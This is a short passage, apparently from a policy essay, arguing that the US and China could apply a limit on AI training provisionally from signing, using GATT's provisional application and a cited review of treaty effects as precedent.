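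None of these methods shortens the first wait, between signature and entry into force. Governments can shorten it by applying a treaty provisionally as soon as they sign it. They applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and Poirier and Hoffman's review links that agreement to lower rates of child labour. The same review found that treaties had larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than after ratification. The US and China could therefore start a limit on training on the day they signed it and ratify it later. Until then, either could usually leave by telling the other that it no longer intended to join.
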